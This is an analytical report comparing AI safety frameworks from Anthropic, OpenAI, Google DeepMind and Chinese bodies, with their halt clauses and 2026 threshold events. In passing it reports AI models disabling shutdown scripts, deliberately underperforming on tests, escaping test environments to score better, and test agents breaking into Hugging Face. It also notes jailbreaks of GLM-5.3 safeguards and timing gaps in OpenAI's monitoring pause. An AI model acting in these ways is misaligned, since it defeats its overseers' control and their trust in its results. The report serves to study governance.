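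The main problem is that even an honest company has a reason to interpret unclear evidence favorably, because concluding that its model is over a threshold may force it to pay for expensive safeguards or delay a product. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting the RSP, because the old policy attached such heavy consequences to the higher thresholds that it discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached them. Version 3 weakens that incentive by attaching fewer consequences, but declaring a model highly capable still makes an external review more likely.

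Anthropic replies that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing Risk Reports, so it is treating external review as an experiment. OpenAI similarly promises outside tests only where good ones are available. Their caution has some merit, because a reviewer needs rare expertise and access to a company's secrets, and Anthropic's own rules on independence exclude many of the people who have both.

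But the companies are partly responsible for fixing the shortage of auditors. Williams and Freund point out that a commitment to work with new auditing organizations would give people a reason to found them. METR's 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which used internal data, shows that capable outsiders can already do part of the work. The shortage also doesn't justify letting Anthropic decide when a review is needed. The company could let the Trust make that decision every time, and reviewers could cover as much as their capacity allows.

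Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably to replace self-assessment with third-party governance of all the leading developers. The third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until then.

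## Whom the principle binds in China

The AI-45° law comes from a research laboratory, and no company has to follow it. A company must satisfy a government regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a requirement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly do not face. But the regulator does not apply the AI-45° law. The principle closely resembles the Chinese state's older, vaguer formula about balancing development and security. The rules that developers must obey differ from both and mostly concern the content of chatbots' answers.

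### Development and security in state texts

Chinese leaders have paired development with security for more than a decade. In April 2014, Xi Jinping told the new National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gives equal weight to cybersecurity and the growth of information technology, and the Data Security Law of 2021 commits the state to coordinating development and security. In 2023, the government applied the same principle to chatbots in Article 3 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (Yao, 2025) calls the approach "two hands, both strong".

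The formula's latest version is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. One sentence gives development and security equal weight, but also calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes risk prevention both the starting point and the goal. A reader could use it to support almost any order of importance. The order also varies between languages. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), puts development before safety in its Chinese name.

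The AI-45° law has the same basic structure as the formula. Yao warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that bad governance could stifle innovation. These two dangers correspond to the two sides of Bowen Zhou's diagonal. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, so its researchers may well have chosen a principle that officials would find familiar.

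In the state formula, "development" includes economic growth and the spread of AI through industry, whereas the horizontal axis of the Shanghai graph covers only what AI systems can do. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and TC260's list of AI risks covers both, from false answers to foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. China could therefore become more secure in this sense by making its own chips, even if no model moved up Zhou's safety axis.

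The formula also sets no rate, so an official could cite it to tighten the rules or to relax them. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended this flexibility in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Wen recommends a "dynamic balance" with no fixed point, which is closer to an if-then commitment than to a diagonal because riskier innovations get stronger safety measures and less risky ones get weaker measures.

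### Registration and security assessment

The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, are China's first specific regulation on generative AI services, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Almost any general-purpose chatbot fits that description. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, then submits the results to the CAC, which can run its own tests.

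TC260 specified the tests in a technical document in February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. The 2024 document contains these requirements:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
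| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight are breaches of what the document calls core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and answers too unreliable for specialized uses such as medicine.

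The last two rows of the table are a little like the two sides of Zhou's diagonal, because a provider can fail by refusing too little or too much. But the pass marks stay the same however capable the model is, so this standard would be a horizontal line on the Shanghai graph. A model ten times as capable as its predecessor would still have to refuse only 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

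That rate may be tolerable for insults or rumors, but it would be far too low for help with weapons, since an attacker can keep trying. In the same document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these dangers.

The Interim Measures also do not cover AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research without this assessment, even though Anthropic expects the risks from misaligned AI to appear first inside AI companies.

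### Other binding rules

China has added further duties for particular uses. According to a University of Cologne analysis, providers of human-like AI services need a security assessment when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or pass 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must also show a reminder to anyone who uses such a service for more than two hours without a break. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on AI companions also ban virtual partners for minors. None of these triggers depends on whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

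Separate ethics review regulations from April 2026 require companies to set up committees that review AI projects. Such a committee could consider catastrophic risk, but it would belong to the company whose project it reviews, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

The closest thing in Chinese law to a duty that grows with capability comes from the courts. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) analyzes a Supreme People's Court opinion on harm caused by AI. When the AI exists only as software, the provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But according to the court's official commentary, developers and providers owe users more care as their systems become more autonomous. Like the AI-45° law, this duty requires more caution as AI advances. It applies only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so it is a poor defense against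 a catastrophe.

### How far the state looks for catastrophic risk

Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of discussions around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Asia Society also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. If both findings are right, the laboratories' safety work will tend to follow the authorities' priorities, and so for now will mostly concern information security and political content.

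State-linked institutes test for some of the relevant dangers. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT rated nine of them medium risk, but that most of the safety test results CAICT has published are anonymous. The public cannot use anonymous results to hold a particular company to account.

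According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Around the end of 2025, the think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That was before the AI incidents of 2026, and official concern has increased since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

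### The national safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the main state document on these extreme risks, and it is voluntary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0, from September 2024, as more like a declaration of goals and principles. TC260 already wrote in that version that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

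Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also introduced a scheme for grading risks, which each industry's regulators were supposed to adapt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that the framework was not binding, but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

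TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). This version covers misaligned behavior in much more detail. TC260 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to score better. It also writes that AI is showing a self-accelerating trend, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control.

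Version 3.0 grades risk by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is, then matches measures to the grade. This resembles the Shanghai framework's zones, except that widespread use can raise the grade even if the system's abilities stay the same.

The framework has moved slowly on catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that TC260 had called for "consensus-based guidelines" on the subject. In version 3.0, TC260 is still calling for study of such guidelines.

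A voluntary text can matter a great deal in China if officials use it when they inspect companies. Wen calls version 3.0 a yardstick for regulators, which gives companies a reason to meet it before anyone orders them to. This gives it more weight than a typical Western white paper. But the framework consists largely of general advice, which is hard to violate, and it makes outside safety assessments optional for developers.

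### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance, a body linked to CAICT, published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies endorsed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covers the pledge. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and invest in frontier safety research. They named no capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, so these were not if-then commitments.

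AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments in 2025, and that no Chinese signatory, including Zhipu, had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

Chinese companies were still well behind in publishing safety frameworks in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, all of them Western. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to have published capability thresholds of their own.

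**Zhipu** has gone furthest. The open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia AI is the clearest link between a Chinese developer and the Shanghai texts, although it offers general advice to developers and contains no promise about Zhipu's own models. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Anthropic, a competitor, judged the model's eventual safeguards very weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks.

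DeepSeek is harder to judge. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls the behavior of AI agents "untrustworthy". An anonymous source claims that DeepSeek privately tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release. A LessWrong post about *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* estimates a less than one-in-five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind. Private tests might make DeepSeek's models safer, but outsiders can't check them.

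Other companies have taken smaller steps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes an Alibaba report on the company's alignment methods, red teaming and content screening. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was restricting the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. These safeguards and staff are useful, but without a published threshold nobody can say when a company would have to add more.

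Some industry leaders doubt that the problem has reached China yet. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that American companies were debating, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. Zhou, by contrast, thinks capability is already too far ahead of safety. The two can disagree this openly because the AI-45° law places no obligation on Huawei.

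### The announcements of November 2026

China has no national law specifically on AI. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. 覃 (2026) reports in the Caixin article *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") that this law would provide the main structure of a wider legal system. Further legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government also plans safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

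The life-cycle standards could matter most for catastrophic risk. If they cover training and internal use, they could close the gap that the Interim Measures leave before a public launch. Wang gave no date for the law and did not mention capability thresholds. Legal scholars have already written at least three model AI laws that the government could draw on, but it is not bound by them. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

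In the middle of the month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI. A shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), followed on the journal's website on 27 November. Its author writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The author also argues that traditional assessments cannot easily predict what advanced agents will be able to do, which is a problem for any system of thresholds.

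*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The article of 27 November emphasizes that these risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone, which is an argument for international cooperation but leaves open what a company such as DeepSeek should do in the meantime.

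### State power and the lack of a duty

One view is that the Chinese state can compel far more than any voluntary policy can. The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market and, under the Interim Measures, suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct serious problems. California's SB 53, by contrast, mainly requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

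This is a real advantage, but it would work best against a service running on Chinese servers, and many of China's best models are open-weight. China could restrict their publication in advance, and has introduced new export controls on AI. In October, Concordia AI judged that these controls would not end open-weight releases. The state also has to know about a danger before it can act, and its mandatory tests were mostly designed to find other problems.

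The AI-45° law changes nothing legally, because it imposes no duty on developers. A Chinese company could let safety fall further behind capability every year and still register its chatbot, as long as the chatbot met the fixed pass marks.

The principle may still influence the rules through Zhou, one of its authors, who chairs a national standards group on AI safety. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the Ministry of Public Security's research institute and other state bodies. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If future standards included tests for dangerous capabilities, and registration depended on passing them, Chinese developers would face a binding if-then rule, and the government would judge whether they had met it. Such a rule would probably draw more on the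 Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines than on the diagonal, which is much harder to inspect.

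## What each framework says about halting development

A company that wants to halt work on a dangerous model can stop its training, its internal use or its release. Stopping training keeps the model from becoming more capable. Stopping internal use prevents employees and the company's own AI agents from working with it. If the company stops only the release, it can still use and improve the model, and thieves can still try to steal it.

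All three companies hold back releases under some conditions, but they differ much more on training. In Seoul in 2024, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case. Of their current frameworks, only OpenAI's has a comparably direct instruction to stop developing a model.

### Anthropic's pause clause before 2026

In 2023, by its own later account, Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless protective measures kept the risks acceptable.

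Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place immediately:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, for example, or move its weights to an isolated network.
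2. If interim measures were not enough to prevent misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If they were not enough to prevent theft, it would delete the weights.
3. Anthropic would not train another model as capable as the one it could not secure. It would track each new model's capability during pretraining, and if the new model caught up, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

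The training pause depended only on the security of the weights. If Anthropic had secure servers but inadequate misuse filters, it could keep training a model but not release it. This makes sense because filters matter only when people use a model, whereas a thief could steal the weights at any time.

Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions rarely, which was realistic for ASL-3. ASL-4 was a bigger problem because Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached it, but had not yet defined that level. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it expected to need at least enough security to stop theft by states. If Anthropic could not achieve that, its policy implied a pause in training that might last for years.

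A footnote allowed an exception to Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

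### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Version 3.0 of the RSP removed these steps in February 2026. Anthropic said three problems had together made the old policy hard to sustain. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher levels called for protections that one company could hardly provide alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to comply with, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

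The main argument in Anthropic's current policy is about collective action. The total risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that pauses alone may achieve little or even make matters worse. An invented example shows when this is true. Suppose four careless developers each have a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 1 percent chance, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

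1 − 0.97⁴ × 0.99 ≈ 12.4 percent

If the careful developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 percent. Its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk from everyone else, is about 0.9 percentage points.

Stopping could also affect the other four companies, which might gain the careful company's customers and staff, lose access to its safety research, or face less pressure to match its protections. If each one's risk rose from 3 to 3.5 percent, the overall chance would be 13.3 percent, higher than before the pause. The pause becomes harmful once each competitor's risk exceeds about 3.24 percent, so even a small effect on them would be enough.

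The argument holds if pausing affects competitors in this way, but Anthropic does not estimate the size of the effect. A pause could also have the opposite effect, by alarming governments into action or giving competitors a reason to slow down. It would then reduce the risk by more than the careful company's own share.

Careless developers can also use the marginal-risk argument. If one of the four stopped, the chance of a catastrophe would still be about 9.6 percent, so that company could truthfully argue that most of the danger would remain without it. All five could continue for the same reason, even though the risk in the example would disappear if they all stopped. Anthropic recognizes this problem and requires approval from its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

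### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The argument that it did is that a pause commitment matters most when it is hard to keep and competitors are catching up, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment because of that kind of pressure. Anthropic also withdrew it early, since it writes that the situation in which careful developers pause and others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The footnote in version 2.2 already let the company lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor appeared, so it could have kept the commitment until then.

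Anthropic's own account of what worked in its old policy also supports the critics. The company says the policy pushed it to build better safeguards by making them a requirement for training and launching models. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure, but its goals are not binding, and missing one does not stop a training run.

Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest security level for model weights, is currently impossible to show how hard the higher levels could be. This example is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 for its two most demanding thresholds. SL4 may also be too hard for one company, but RAND's judgment about SL5 does not show that.

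In Anthropic's defense, version 2.2 allowed the Board to change the policy, and readers could already see from the exception for reckless competitors that the safeguards might be lowered. Anthropic also announced and explained the change. It could instead have kept the word "pause" and defined ASL-4 so loosely that a pause would never happen, which would have been harder to notice and worse for safety.

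Karnofsky, who has a financial interest in Anthropic, gave a more general defense in advance when he warned in 2024 that such promises would not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities. On that view, commitments are useful mainly because they get protections built and prepare for regulation. METR's original idea also made an exception for developers facing dangerous competitors, as long as they admitted that their own scaling was unsafe. Anthropic keeps part of that condition by promising to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from others.

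Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than violating it, but the practical difference is small for anyone who had relied on the company to stop under competitive pressure. METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies does not reflect the change because it used version 2.2.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three scenarios involving competitors. Two of them require Anthropic to delay if it cannot meet a safety standard.

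| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Is delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
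| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No |

A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the automated research threshold. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen would not trigger either delay unless it had also crossed that threshold.

The most important gap is in the situation Anthropic is most worried about, where four competitors have highly capable models and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, however careful the other three are, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures.

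The required evidence also makes delay less likely. If Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each of four competitors can make a strong safety argument, and treats these judgments as independent, it can be only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) sure that all four can. Competitors keep much of the relevant information secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know for certain whether a scenario applies.

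Anthropic's standard for starting a delay is higher than its standard for ending one. It has to delay only if there is "clear evidence" that it is ahead, but it may resume once it no longer believes its lead is significant. This favors continuing development when the evidence is unclear.

Versions 2.2 and 3.4 would both hold Anthropic back if it were far ahead and could not make its model safe, and both would let it continue if a competitor were reckless. They differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. In that case, Anthropic would stop under version 2.2 unless it found a reason to use the exception, while under version 3.4 it can continue unless it has good evidence for one of the two scenarios that require delay.

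In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause outside these scenarios. In the current text, it promises to "strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This leaves Anthropic free to be more careful than its policy requires, but an outsider could not show that it had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in any tracked category, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This instruction contains no condition about competitors.

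The most sensible reading of the instruction is that OpenAI must stop development, decide what safeguards are necessary, put them in place and only then resume. The word "specified" alone would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had written down what safeguards it needed, possibly long before it had built them. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

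The scope of "development" is less clear, since it could mean work on that one model or on every model of similar ability. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to its announcement. This was narrower than halting all development of the model.

The instruction doesn't mention internal use either. OpenAI's researchers may use a model to write code or run experiments for its successor, so a halt that allowed this would slow progress less than it seemed to. The framework requires extra protection for Critical models during development, but it doesn't bar staff from using them.

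At the High level, OpenAI holds back only deployment, which in cybersecurity includes large-scale internal use. Training may continue.

OpenAI's framework does not call for a halt over dangers outside its tracked categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, so a model could become extremely persuasive without triggering a halt. Some critics objected to the removal (Fortune, 2025). A model that could copy itself and resist shutdown would not trigger a halt either, unless it also reached the Critical level in hacking or self-improvement.

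OpenAI's competitor clause could shorten a halt. If another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field, under the conditions described earlier. At the Critical level, it could therefore set a weaker standard and resume development sooner. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's old exception in one respect, because OpenAI has to confirm that the competitor has already built or released such a model, while Anthropic could have acted when a competitor was about to cross a threshold.

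The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This is a fair criticism of the conditions for resuming development, but less so of the instruction to halt, which is the clearest in any of the three companies' current frameworks.

OpenAI has since added a faster pause that does not depend on the Critical level. Under the monitoring rules in its August 2026 post, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to one run rather than a whole model, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It is also easier to apply than a capability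 threshold, because staff respond to what a model appears to have done instead of estimating what it could do.

Half an hour may still be too long. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so almost an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. An agent that can break into well-defended systems could do a lot of damage in that time unless its isolation holds.

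### No explicit duty to halt training at Google DeepMind

Google's framework requires an internal governance body to accept the remaining risk before a model over a threshold is released. For stealth and AI research, the rule also covers high-risk internal use. Google's framework is therefore more explicit than OpenAI's about stopping some internal uses of a model.

Google treats training differently, stating that safeguards against misuse are unnecessary for "internal deployment or further development". Its main condition on further development is the security of the model weights, and the exceptions described earlier let Google accept weaker security than recommended.

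The framework also states when Google will consider further development acceptable, but not what happens otherwise. It does not instruct Google to stop training a model whose weights it cannot protect, though a reader might reasonably infer that Google would. The exceptions also make it unlikely that Google would ever have to conclude that its security was inadequate.

If a Critical model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. This could be valuable, since a government might be able to order a halt or help secure the model. But Google doesn't commit to making the disclosure, and it leaves the decision to stop to the government.

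### What the Shanghai texts imply

In its July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory describes the Shanghai framework's red zone as "necessitating suspension of development and/or deployment". The report does not mention an exception for developers whose competitors are careless.

The phrase "and/or" leaves open the choice between the two halts, and the right choice would presumably depend on the danger. Suspending deployment could be enough if the main risk were that criminals might use the model, provided that nobody could steal the weights. It would not be enough if the model might copy itself to other machines or deceive its developers, because the danger could arise during training or internal tests.

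The red-zone description also gives no conditions for ending a suspension. The laboratory did not have to decide this in July 2025 because it found no model in the red zone. The red-zone rule is stricter as written than Anthropic's current policy, but the Shanghai framework binds only developers that choose to follow it, while Anthropic's promises bind a company that develops frontier models.

The AI-45° law is less clear about halting. When safety falls behind capability, a developer can slow capability, speed up safety or do both. Suppose safety is 30 points below capability and the law tolerates a gap of 10. If safety improves by s points a year and capability by c, the time needed to return to the permitted range is

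20 / (s − c) years

If safety improves by 8 points a year, halting capability growth would bring development back into the range in two and a half years. With capability growing by 4 points a year, it would take five years, and with capability growing by 8 points, it would never happen. To return in two and a half years while capability grows by 8 points a year, the developer would have to improve safety by 16 points a year.

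Under the AI-45° law, these two solutions are equally good, but a company can halt training immediately, whereas more money and staff may not produce enough progress in safety research. The law therefore implies that a company must slow capability development if safety research falls short, and halt it completely if safety stops improving.

The Shanghai researchers seem to prefer speeding up safety work to halting development. In Bowen Zhou's analogy, a climber neither ignores danger nor stands still. In the AI-45° law, the researchers also warn against holding capability back for too long. The laboratory found with SafeWork-R1 that more general ability can help a model recognize harmful requests, so halting capability development might also slow some safety progress.

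The AI-45° law sets no deadline for returning to the 45° line. It allows short-term fluctuations, so a developer that had fallen behind on safety could keep describing the gap as temporary. Sun and colleagues' later version is stricter and requires a system that crosses a red line to halt before its developers rebuild it. This requirement depends on a specific danger, so it is more like an if-then commitment than a consequence of the 45° line.

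### Why a joint halt is hard

A joint pause would address the concern that competitors continue when one company pauses, but Anthropic's appendix would not produce one even if every company adopted it. For example, two companies might have equally capable models, with neither able to make a strong safety argument. Neither would be in the lead, and neither would have a competitor with strong safety measures. Both could therefore continue without breaking their policies, even if each would have preferred a joint pause.

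A promise to stop if the other company also stops would solve that part of the problem. But each company would need to know that the other had stopped training and trust it not to resume in secret. They would also have to agree on which work to stop. A company ahead in pretraining might favor limiting reinforcement learning, while its competitor might favor limiting pretraining.

An agreement among several companies to pause development could also look like an illegal restriction on output, even if they made it for safety reasons. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, although each company is free to slow down on its own.

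The risk of a lawsuit could make companies more cautious about even discussing a pause, because their lawyers would have to consider how each conversation might look in court. It could also discourage public promises that depend on what competitors do, although those promises are one of the few ways companies can coordinate without negotiating in private.

Companies can probably share test methods or information about jailbreaks with little legal risk, but an agreement to stop training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal for shared limits on capability could raise the same problem if companies enforced the limits among themselves.

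With a formal exemption from antitrust law, companies could use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors. Guidance from regulators could make safety talks easier, but it might not protect an agreement to halt development from antitrust law.

A law that required every developer to stop under the same conditions would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. However, it would apply only to developers within that government's jurisdiction. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom, but an international halt would also need a way for each country to verify that the others had stopped.

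### The halt clauses compared

The table includes Anthropic's old policy to show what changed.

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Exceptions | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | A model needs ASL-3 protections that Anthropic cannot provide, even with interim measures | Use of the model if misuse protection fails; training of equally or more capable models if weight security fails | A competitor crosses a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures; the Board could change the policy |
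| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | A model crosses the automated research threshold, Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors are demonstrably careful, and Anthropic falls short of the required standard | Development and deployment, as needed | No duty to delay if Anthropic has no clear lead and a relevant competitor is careless | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy; the Board can change it after consulting the Trust |
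| OpenAI, High | A model reaches High capability without sufficient safeguards | External release; in cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor has a comparable model with weaker safeguards | The chief executive or a designee; the Board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model reaches Critical capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards | Further development | The same competitor clause | The chief executive or a designee; the Board can reverse the decision |
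| Google DeepMind | Google judges the remaining risk at a threshold unacceptable | External release; for stealth and AI research, also high-risk internal use; no explicit halt to training | Google may consider competitors' weaker protections when it judges misuse risk and weight security | Internal governance bodies |
| Shanghai risk framework | A model enters the red zone | Development, deployment or both | None stated | Not specified |
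| AI-45° law | Safety stays too far behind capability for too long | Nothing explicitly; capability must slow if safety cannot catch up | Short-term fluctuations | Nobody needs to, because the law binds no one |

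## What the companies did when thresholds were reached

OpenAI and Anthropic each reached one of their most serious thresholds in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical capability in cybersecurity and paused part of its work. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold but did not announce a pause.

### OpenAI's Astra

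In early August, OpenAI's tests during Astra's development showed a large improvement in the model's coding and hacking. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on a model because of cyber risks.

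On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra or hacking were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in any field, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra later that month.

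The Preparedness Framework caused only part of this slowdown. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also stopped some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
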